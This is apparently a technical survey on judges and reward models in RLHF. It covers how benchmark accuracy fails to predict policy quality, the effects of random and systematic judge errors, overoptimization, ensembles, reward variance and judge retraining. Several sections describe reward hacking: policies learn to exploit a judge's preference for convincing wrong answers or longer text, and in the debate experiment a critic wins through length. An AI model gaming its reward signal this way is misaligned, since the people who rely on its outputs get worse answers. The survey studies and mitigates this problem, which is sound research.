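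The judges built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the highest benchmark scores but produced the weakest policies, apart from those trained with deliberately poor judges. Two judges had the same preference data and training settings and differed only in their starting model. The Llama judge beat the Tulu judge on the benchmark (72.9 against 67.9) and at best-of-n selection (56.4 against 53.8), but its policy reached only 54.5 after PPO, compared with 60.4 under the Tulu judge. This happened even though Tulu 3 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both come from the same Llama 3.1 base model.

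Malik and colleagues recommend using a high-scoring judge's recipe to train a new judge from the policy's own starting model, instead of downloading the high-scoring judge. They do not establish why a mismatch between the two starting models hurts, but they found that judges slightly favor responses from their own starting model or its relatives. The range of the scores may also matter, because PPO uses the size of the scores and accuracy does not measure how widely they vary. In the DPO experiments described earlier, judges unrelated to the policy, such as PairRM, often worked well, so the problem may be smaller for DPO, which uses only the order of the responses.

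### Checking benchmarks against human votes

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to compare the trained policies. Their benchmark, PPE, contains 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from one model.

Frick and colleagues had nine judges label the same data to see which scores predict training results. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each judge's top-ranked response became the chosen one, and the rejected one came from a randomly drawn rank that was the same for every judge. The researchers then trained one policy per judge with DPO and collected 12,190 votes on the results in September 2024.

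The best policy, trained under Athene-RM-70B, had an Arena score of 1216, and the worst, trained under Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had 1172. With that gap, users would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56 percent of the time. The starting model scored 1178, and four of the nine judges produced policies that were no better than it. ArmoRM's policy scored 1189, an improvement within the margin of error.

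RewardBench would have been a poor way to choose a judge here. Nemotron's judge, which finished last, had narrowly beaten ArmoRM on it, and across the nine judges, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with lower human ratings. PPE predicted those ratings much better, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on individual human votes was the most useful measure, while a judge's ability to rank whole models had almost no predictive value. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to a judge's weakest categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain, even if the judge is good on average.

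With only nine judges, the correlation of 0.77 is a rough estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures against the same nine outcomes, so some could correlate well by chance. They trained offline, and all nine judges output scores, so the result may not hold for online training or generative judges.

Ma and colleagues go further, calling accuracy on their benchmark a faithful predictor of how a judge will affect the policy it trains, but their evidence is weaker. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and PPO results was 0.37, based on six scalar judges and a 0.5-billion-parameter policy. A random ordering of six judges would produce a correlation at least that high about a quarter of the time.

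Two generative judges with similar benchmark scores can also produce very different training results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a larger judge trained for the task. Their scores differed by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. *R-Align* then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and rewards rose steadily in both runs. On an average of general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, the policy trained under Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained under RRM-32B collapsed.

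### Thinking and answer-only judges in the same loop

Angel Raychev, Nathan Lile and Rafael Rafailov, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (October 2026), tested static accuracy against training results in an online loop. The task was creative writing, and every model came from the Qwen3 family. The experiment had four steps:

1. Fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This is the gold evaluator. It outputs only a verdict, and it agreed with the votes on 79 percent of held-out pairs.
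2. Have the gold evaluator label about 21,800 story pairs, and use those labels to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At each size, train one answer-only judge and one thinking judge.
3. Train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. The policy writes two stories per prompt, the judge compares them in both orders, and contradictory verdicts cancel, which removes the pair.
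4. Every ten training steps, have the gold evaluator compare the policy's stories with those of other policies, and convert the results into Elo ratings. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 percent.

On the fixed test pairs, the thinking judge was more accurate at every size. In the loop, the answer-only judge usually trained the better policy. The table gives its lead in the policy's peak rating, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

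| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Its average lead across all eight was 126 points, equivalent to a win rate of about 67 percent. Averaging each run's five best snapshots gives the same seven wins and an average lead of 107 points. Policies trained under answer-only judges also declined less after their peak, losing an average of 60 points compared with 130 for the others.

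The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty because they account only for the sampling of comparisons, not for variation between training runs, and each setting had only one run. Ratings could also swing widely within a run. In a related experiment, one policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps, an increase as large as the average lead in the table. The eight settings also aren't independent, since four of them use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges.

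Accuracy was also a poor guide to when to stop training a judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a thinking judge at seven points during its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7 to 82.3 percent. The checkpoint at 79.2 percent trained a better policy than the final checkpoint did.

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy

One reason is that errors on different pairs have different effects. Let Δ be how much more the policy favors the better response than the reference model does, measured as a difference of log ratios. The DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ) if the judge labels the pair correctly and −log σ(−βΔ) if it gets the label backwards. Subtracting the gradients gives

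$$\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{wrong}}-\nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{right}}=\beta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta$$

The damage from a wrong label depends on ∇Δ, the direction and size of the change that would make the policy favor the better response more. A judge whose errors point in many directions may do little harm, because they partly cancel. If a judge makes fewer errors but they all favor, say, melodramatic endings, they add up. Static accuracy weights every error equally and is measured on pairs written by people, while the training loop uses pairs written by a policy that keeps changing. Raychev and colleagues offer this kind of argument as a possible explanation but did not have the data to test it.

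A policy trained under a 4-billion-parameter thinking judge clearly overoptimized for that judge. Between steps 320 and 460, its rating from the judge rose from 1,808 to 1,971, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 501.

Wang and colleagues, who developed ranking-based rewards, found a similar gap with a different cause. Their generative judge was much better than the scalar one at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but it lost most of that advantage when they used its token probabilities as rewards. Using token probabilities can't explain the creative-writing result, because DPO uses the verdicts directly.

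### Judges larger than the policy

A policy can benefit from a judge larger than itself. When answer-only judges trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, its five best snapshots averaged 1,467 under a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 under an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,630 under a 14-billion-parameter judge. Results improved less steadily with size for thinking judges, and the policy scored slightly higher under the 8-billion-parameter judge (1,488) than under the largest (1,437).

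The small policy with the 14-billion-parameter judge almost matched an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge, which averaged 1,645. Developers need the judge only during training but run the policy for every user, so it may be better to spend compute on a larger judge. In a model fitted to the eight answer-only runs, each doubling of the judge's size corresponds to 136 more Elo points and each doubling of the policy's size to 176, but eight runs are too few to make the exact figures reliable.

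These judges share a model family and training data, so they differ almost only in size. The judges in Frick and colleagues' experiment also differed in data and methods, and the 340-billion-parameter judge came last.

Larger policies also peaked sooner under a thinking judge. With the judge fixed at 4 billion parameters, the two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. Larger policies may learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses faster, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

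### How far the creative-writing result goes

The main doubt about the result is that the gold evaluator is itself an answer-only judge from the same model family. On the fixed story pairs, the thinking judges agreed with it more often than the answer-only judges did. But on unfamiliar text, fine-tuned judges may revert to the preferences of the models they came from, and the answer-only judges may then share more of the gold evaluator's preferences. If so, policies trained with the answer-only judges would get higher ratings without writing better stories. Raychev and colleagues suggest comparing the gold evaluator with the original 32-billion-parameter model on stories from early and late in training, but they haven't done so.

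A check with another evaluator, Qwen3-235B, was inconclusive. It compared the best stories from each side and preferred those from the answer-only judge's policy in 42 of 80 cases (17 of 40 with 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 of 40 with 14-billion-parameter ones). This evaluator is also an answer-only Qwen3 model.

A high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing either. When policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge opened 94 percent of its stories with the same line. The gold evaluator compares stories for one prompt at a time, so it can't penalize a policy for repeating an opening across prompts.

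Something other than reasoning may have made the thinking judges worse at training policies. The answer-only judges learned by imitating correct verdicts, while the thinking judges learned through reinforcement learning, so the two groups differed in training method as well as format. Creative writing also gives a judge little to verify, so the result could be different in math or code, where written reasoning can catch errors.

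### What to measure instead

The most direct improvement is to measure a judge's accuracy on the current policy's responses. For prompts with checkable answers, a developer can follow PPE's method of sampling many responses, checking them with a program, and counting how often the judge prefers a correct one to an incorrect one. For other prompts, people or a trusted evaluator must label the pairs. With 400 labeled pairs, the margin of error for a judge's accuracy is about 4 percentage points, too wide to separate judges at 79 and 82 percent. Testing both judges on the same pairs usually reduces the uncertainty in the difference between them.

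A developer should repeat the accuracy measurement as training goes on. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the Llama-based judges were the best at selecting from the starting policy's own responses, yet the policies trained with them gained less from PPO than those trained with any other judges except the deliberately poor ones. There is no proof yet that tracking accuracy this way would predict the better judge. Raychev and colleagues' stored data did not let them match verdicts on individual responses, so they couldn't check whether the answer-only judges were more accurate on the policies' responses.

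*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful to a policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO. Its "harm-aware" accuracy weights errors by the harm they do. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, this measure usually correlated better with results after RLHF than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

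When judges write out their reasoning, developers can also check the reasons. Lai and colleagues measured the mismatch rate, the share of correct verdicts whose reasons did not match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, it was 59 percent for RRM-32B, the judge whose policy collapsed, and 40 percent for Qwen3-14B. Training Qwen3-14B further on verdicts alone raised its accuracy from 74.1 to 75.5 percent but also raised its mismatch rate to 47 percent. Rewarding sound reasons as well raised accuracy to 76.3 percent and lowered the mismatch rate to 29 percent, and Lai and colleagues report that this judge also trained better policies. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the matches, so the measure may favor judges that reason the way Gemini does.

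Once a developer has narrowed the choice to two or three judges, they can train a small policy under each and use an evaluator from a different model family to compare the policies. These trial runs must be long enough to reveal a late decline. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy trained under a fine-tuned thinking judge peaked at 803, while one trained under the same model without fine-tuning peaked at 542. By step 460, the policy trained under the fine-tuned judge had fallen to 501, behind the other policy.

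## How judge errors limit what the policy can learn

Some of a judge's errors cost the policy far more than others, and a short derivation identifies the costly ones.

### Which errors matter

Let r be the true reward and r̂ the judge's score. J(π) is the KL-penalized objective computed with r, and Ĵ(π) is the same objective computed with r̂. The ideal policy π* maximizes J, while perfect training against the judge produces the policy π̂ that maximizes Ĵ. Adding and subtracting Ĵ splits the loss from using the judge into three parts:

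$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ maximizes Ĵ. Each of the other two brackets compares the two objectives for a single policy, so the KL penalties cancel and only the rewards remain:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big[r-\hat r\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}\big[\hat r-r\big]$$

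The trained policy's true reward falls short of the ideal policy's by at most the average amount the judge underrates the ideal policy's responses plus the average amount it overrates the trained policy's responses. Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change this sum, because it lowers the first term and raises the second by the same amount.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 10, 7 and 2, and there is no KL penalty. The judge scores them 8, 9 and −50. The policy learns to write B, which has a true reward 3 points lower than A's. This loss is within the bound of (10 − 8) + (9 − 7) = 4, the sum of the judge's errors on A and B. The judge's 52-point error on C has no effect, because neither this policy nor the optimal policy under the true rewards writes C. If the judge had scored C at 9.5 instead, its error on C would have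 been only 7.5 points, but the policy would have learned to write C and lost 8 points.

Underrating a bad response is harmless, but overrating one makes the policy produce it more often, even if the starting policy rarely writes it. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain kind of bad response once in 10,000 times, and the judge overrates it by one point relative to everything else. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy under the judge writes it 69 percent of the time. A benchmark of ordinary size would probably contain no example of it.

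### Random errors

Some errors are unrelated to what the responses contain. Suppose the true probability that response A beats B is p, and the judge reverses each verdict at random with probability e. The probability that the label favors A is then p′ = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p), which rearranges to

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\,\big(p-\tfrac12\big)$$

As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses, but its lead is multiplied by 1 − 2e. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a developer needs 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to measure the smaller lead as reliably. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20 percent, 6.25 times at 30 percent and 25 times at 40 percent.

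*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that, for DPO and related losses, a model trained on N labels keeps a low error if e is below one half by at least a multiple of √(log N/N). The number of labels needed therefore again grows as 1/(1 − 2e)², apart from a logarithmic factor. The multiple is larger when the model's internal representations of the two kinds of example are less tightly clustered, so subtle distinctions need more data. The proof assumes an idealized distribution of these representations and a short training run.

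Random flips also limit how strongly DPO favors the better response. Let m be the DPO margin, the β-scaled log ratio of the better response minus that of the worse one. If the better response should always win, the expected loss with flipped labels is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(m)-e\log\sigma(-m)$$

Without flips, the loss keeps falling as m grows. With flips, it is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − e, which gives m = log((1 − e)/e), or 1.39 at a flip rate of 20 percent. At β = 1, the policy would then favor the better response by 4 to 1, relative to the reference model. But m includes the factor β, so at β = 0.1 the same m gives a ratio of 4¹⁰, about a million to one. At common settings, random errors therefore mainly increase the amount of data needed.

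Developers can change the loss to allow for flips. Conservative DPO, described in *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025), treats each label as correct with probability 1 − e. The labels are already noisy, so this softens them a second time and lowers the cap from 1.39 to 0.75 at a 20 percent flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces a loss that removes the cap:

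$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(m)-e\,\ell(-m)}{1-2e},\qquad \ell(m)=-\log\sigma(m)$$

Here m is computed with the labeled winner first. At a flip rate of 20 percent, the formula gives the label as written a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Averaged over the flips, the corrected loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, but its individual terms vary more, so extra data is still needed. The correction also requires a known flip rate that is the same for every pair, whereas a real judge makes more mistakes on close pairs than on easy ones.

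### Systematic errors

More labels don't help if the judge makes the same kind of mistake each time, and picking the top-scoring response makes the problem worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which the judge's score is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both follow bell curves. When a response scores some amount above average, the expected share of that amount that reflects real quality is

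$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If the judge's errors vary as much as response quality does, half of the apparent gain from picking the best-scoring response is error. The best-scoring of 16 responses then appears to be 2.5 standard deviations of quality above average but is actually 1.25 above.

This selection favors every kind of error, but the policy can learn only errors that follow a pattern. Unrelated errors largely cancel out, while a judge's preference for long responses pushes the policy toward longer responses in every batch.

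Even a weak correlation between score and length makes responses longer over successive rounds of training. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the best and worst of 16 responses differ by about 3.5 standard deviations in score on average. With the correlation of 0.06 that Dong and colleagues measured for their judge, the chosen response is on average about 0.2 standard deviations longer than the rejected one. With UltraRM's correlation of 0.19, it is about 0.7 standard deviations longer. The next round starts from these longer responses and favors length again. Longer responses may sometimes deserve their higher scores, but the policy learns to write them whether or not they do.

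### Errors in the three types of judge

A scalar judge gives the same response the same score every time, so a developer cannot average out its errors by scoring the response again. Training the judge on many labels removes some of the random noise in those labels. The remaining error is a fixed function of the prompt and response, and the policy can learn any pattern in it.

A pairwise judge has more random error, because its verdict can depend on the order of the responses or on the reasoning it happens to sample. The 70-billion-parameter version of J1, the thinking judge from Whitehouse and colleagues, was wrong in 27.4 percent of its judgments on PPE Correctness. It changed its verdict with the order on 21.9 percent of pairs. It was wrong in one of the two orders on each of these pairs, so they account for about 11 of the 27.4 percentage points. Roughly 40 percent of its errors are therefore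 random when the order is random, and a developer can remove them by judging each pair in both orders. The other 60 percent occurred in both orders.

In a multi-objective judge, errors can come from the heads or from the gate. If r_i is the true value of quality i, g_i* is its correct weight, and hats mark the judge's estimates, the error in the total is

$$\hat R-R=\sum_i \hat g_i\,(\hat r_i-r_i)+\sum_i(\hat g_i-g_i^*)\,r_i$$

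Averaging over heads would shrink the first sum if the heads' errors were independent. With 19 equally weighted heads, the typical error would fall by a factor of about 4.4. But ArmoRM's heads all take the same frozen hidden state as input, so they probably share many errors.

The second sum can reverse a ranking even when every head's score is correct. In the earlier example, one response scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.2 on safety, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9. If safety deserves a weight of 0.4, the second response should win by 0.66 to 0.62. If the gate gives safety a weight of only 0.25, the first wins by 0.73 to 0.60. The gate is likely to underweight safety on similar prompts too, so the policy can learn to write unsafe answers to them.

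### Why quality rises and then falls

Systematic errors can make training improve a policy and then damage it. Suppose the starting policy answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time, gives a wrong but convincing answer 10 percent of the time, and gives an obviously wrong answer otherwise. The judge scores these answers 0.95, 1 and 0. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective gives the following policies as β falls and the policy can move further from the start:

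| β | Correct | Wrong but convincing | Obviously wrong | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 47% | 16% | 36% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 0.95 |
| 0.05 | 52% | 48% | 0% | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 2% | 98% | 0% | 1.00 |

At first, the policy improves by learning to avoid obviously wrong answers. Once those are gone, it can raise its score only by exploiting the judge's slight preference for convincing wrong answers. The judge's score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when this exploitation begins.

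Gao and colleagues measured this pattern, overoptimization, with GPT-3 models in 2022. A 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold evaluator and labeled 100,000 comparisons, and judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from those labels. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

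where a and b are fitted separately for each method. The term with a is the initial improvement, and the term with b is the growing damage. Under best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

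Larger judges and more preference data both raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training and peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. A KL penalty did no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

Independent errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the decline, because under the variance formula above, true quality always rises with the judge's score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues leave two explanations open. The errors may be independent but follow a different distribution. For example, if huge errors are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error, and true quality falls back toward the average. Alternatively, the errors may not be independent. For example, the judge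 may consistently overrate certain responses, as with the convincing wrong answers.

Overoptimization also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which train the policy without a separate judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these policies' win rates. Adding a length correction to the loss did not prevent win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

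Several judges together can be harder to exploit than one. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five scalar judges with different random seeds on the same data, a quarter of it mislabeled. In best-of-n selection, quality still eventually fell when they averaged the five scores, but not when they used the lowest score or subtracted a penalty for disagreement. One judge that badly overrates a response can raise the average too much, but the lowest score is too high only if all five overrate it.

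With PPO, these two methods also needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent overoptimization. A single judge needed a coefficient of 0.2, and this larger penalty noticeably reduced performance. The models were small, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and mostly 44-million-parameter judges. Judges that differ only in their random seeds also share any error that comes from the data, such as a common preference for length.

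### How much improvement the preference data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its judge. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons, the policy may move a KL distance of K from its start, and p is the chance that any given response is a possible answer to the current prompt. The average gain in true reward is then at most

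$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The bound combines two limits on the policy's gain. First, a policy that moves a distance K can gain at most σ√(2K), even with a perfect judge. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about σ√(2 log N) above average, so the data limit the gain to about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

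With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the data limit is 3.6σ, and the two limits meet at K = 6.4. Ten times as much data raises the data limit only to 4.2σ and the meeting point to K = 8.7. Moving the policy past the meeting point does not raise the bound and risks overoptimization.

M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and excludes the verdicts it gives during policy training. In this model, having a frozen judge label another 100,000 responses therefore doesn't raise the limit, although retraining it on new comparisons could. The model leaves out what a judge learned in pretraining, and it assumes that comparisons provide no information about responses outside them. Real judges generalize to new responses, so the formula is better evidence of how slowly the gains grow than of their exact size.

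Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with a 70-billion-parameter gold evaluator and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each judge, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach. With the smallest judge, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in these peaks, log M 99.0 percent, √M 80.3 percent and M 57.1 percent. The √(log M) fit was clearly better than the log M fit only with the two larger judges.

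The formula still fitted well, though less closely, when random noise reversed 33.6 percent of the labels. This makes sense if random errors mainly reduce the effective amount of data, because the limit depends on M only through its logarithm. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n selection and reweighting of the starting policy's responses, but did not train a policy.

### Accurate judges that teach slowly

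A judge can also slow learning even if it ranks every response correctly. In policy gradient methods, the reward multiplies each response's effect on the policy. If the judge gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the updates are tiny. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the judge's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial average reward variance. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

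"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" also proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily slowly from a perfectly accurate judge and quickly from a very inaccurate one. The inaccurate judge only has to give a high score to one good response that the policy already produces fairly often. The best judge also depends on the policy, since a judge that gives clearly different scores to one policy's responses may give nearly equal scores to another's.

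In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, a policy gradient method, and treated ArmoRM's score as the true reward. Five judges learned from different mixtures of the policy's own responses and outside ones. A sixth was perfectly accurate but had low reward variance. After one epoch, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with a judge's reward variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. Early in training, some of the imperfect judges worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a lower variance than theirs. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the imperfect judges and sometimes fell.

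Variance was a weaker predictor in other versions of the experiment. The correlation was 0.41 with Pythia-1B and 0.26 with different supervised training, and each figure comes from only a few judges. Razin and colleagues also created the perfectly accurate judge artificially, by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the prompts, so the policy learned almost nothing from that half.

GRPO usually removes this handicap, because the common version divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 then give advantages of about 1.2, 0 and −1.2, and so do scores of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.001. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) describes this division as an adaptive step size. Lanchantin and colleagues used a version that only subtracts the average, so small differences in score still produce small advantages. Razin and colleagues tested GRPO with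 public reward models and found that the best judge still varied from policy to policy, but they did not test it with the judge whose scores were artificially shrunk.

Normalization enlarges errors along with real differences. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in the normalized gradient has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. Suppose a judge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.5. Quality then accounts for 94 percent of the variance in scores on a prompt where the responses' true quality has a standard deviation of 2, but only 4 percent on a prompt where it has a standard deviation of 0.1. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores gives both prompts equal influence, although the score differences on the second are almost entirely noise.

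*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found evidence of this problem. With a Bradley-Terry judge, removing the division improved AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard win rates and made responses more varied. With noise-free rewards, removing it made little difference. So normalized GRPO depends on the size of score differences relative to the judge's errors, not on their absolute size.

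DPO never receives the scores, so low variance cannot shrink its updates. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that reward variance cannot explain differences between DPO runs, which rules it out as the reason answer-only judges did better in the creative-writing experiments. Poor separation can still hurt DPO indirectly, because when a judge can barely tell two responses apart, a small error reverses the label and the flip rate approaches one half. Pairing the best and worst of many responses reduces this risk because the gap between them is larger.

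### Can a policy outgrow its judge?

A judge can recognize a good response without being able to write one. In the example with convincing wrong answers, the judge only had to reject obvious mistakes for the policy to go from 30 to 69 percent correct. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* uses this idea to explain why online training works. It first proves that training through a judge gives the same policy as training directly on the preference data if the judge and the policy can represent exactly the same preferences and training is perfect. In practice, however, training through a judge gives better results.

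The experiment used Pythia models that summarize posts. The judge and the policies started from the same checkpoint and used the same preference data. GPT-4o compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter policy won 26.2 percent of the time before preference training, 49.7 percent after offline DPO and 56.1 percent after DPO on fresh responses that the judge labeled. Both DPO runs took the same number of training steps.

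The proposed explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is often simpler than the procedure for writing one, so a model can learn the rule from less data. Training against the judge then limits the search to policies that are optimal under some simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies. The advantage of training against a judge should disappear for tasks where judging is as hard as generating. A simple rule that fits the existing responses may also fail on the new ones the policy learns to write.

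In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested how long a weaker judge remains useful. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on competition-style math problems, using a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to judge whether each solution's final answer was correct. They used the reference answers only to measure the results. The judge could solve 66.7 percent of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that and rose above it, to a peak of 72.6 percent.

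The judge became less reliable as training went on. Kenton and colleagues tracked the correlation between its verdicts and the true correctness of the answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, and found that it fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising even after its accuracy peaked and began to decline.

In the debate version, a second copy of the policy criticized each solution before the judge decided, and earned more reward when the judge rejected the solution. The judge's reliability held steady for much longer. The policy's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A policy trained on the reference answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, its reliability fell faster. However, letting the policy reply to the criticism brought accuracy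 almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge.

Some of the added stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only about half of each batch on solutions. Debate also worked only when critiques were short. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Math may also be an unusually favorable test, because mathematical arguments are easier to check than arguments about taste or values. Even in math, a judge that finds a flaw in a solution may still have to solve the problem to know whether the final answer is wrong.

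Kenton and colleagues also tried a pairwise judge without debate, hoping that showing a correct solution beside a wrong one would make the wrong one less convincing. In this preliminary experiment, the judge's reliability fell faster than when it read one solution at a time, even with the same number of judgments. The judge often preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and the policy learned to satisfy those preferences.

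## Retraining the judge as the policy changes

A fixed judge becomes less reliable during training partly because the policy stops producing the kind of text the judge was trained on. Dong and colleagues note that in a 2022 Anthropic project, the trained policy's responses were on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times as likely under that policy as under the starting one. If a judge was trained only on the starting policy's responses, its training data contains almost nothing similar.

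More data of the old kind may not help. Suppose answers get better with length up to 300 words and worse after that, but the judge can only learn a straight-line relationship between length and quality. From answers of 100 to 250 words, it correctly learns that longer is better. When the policy starts writing 600-word answers, the judge still scores the longest ones highest, however many short answers it trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues more generally that if a judge cannot represent the true reward exactly, training finds the best fit for the responses in its data, which is usually not the best fit for other responses. Even unlimited comparisons and unlimited policy training may then fail to produce the best policy.

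### Refreshing the responses, or the judge as well

Dong and colleagues' loop collects new responses as the policy changes but keeps the judge fixed. In a fuller loop, people also compare the current policy's responses, and the developer retrains the judge on those comparisons.

Anthropic repeatedly retrained its judge in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). In each round, crowdworkers compared responses from Anthropic's best policies. Anthropic added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new judge, and trained a new policy against it. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, the crowdworkers saw responses from several checkpoints and rounds at once.

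A controlled experiment compared two 52-billion-parameter policies trained with judges that had learned from equal amounts of data. One judge learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other learned from about 15,000 of these comparisons, 15,000 comparisons of responses from models that used a judge to pick their best samples, and 15,000 of responses from RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second judge. The amount of data and the training settings can't explain this preference, but the two runs also used partly different prompts.

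Even after retraining on all the data, Anthropic's final judge was less accurate on responses from newer models. It was right on 74 percent of test comparisons from the early models, 70 percent from the models that used best-of-n sampling, and 67 percent from the RLHF policies. Anthropic attributes the drop to better responses being harder to tell apart.

Meta collected more than a million human comparisons in 14 weekly batches and retrained its judges for Llama 2 on them. As the chat model improved, Meta's raters found it harder to choose between responses. *Llama 2* (2023) acknowledges that this kind of fine-tuning can require a lot of computation and human annotation.

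### Four rounds with a simulated rater

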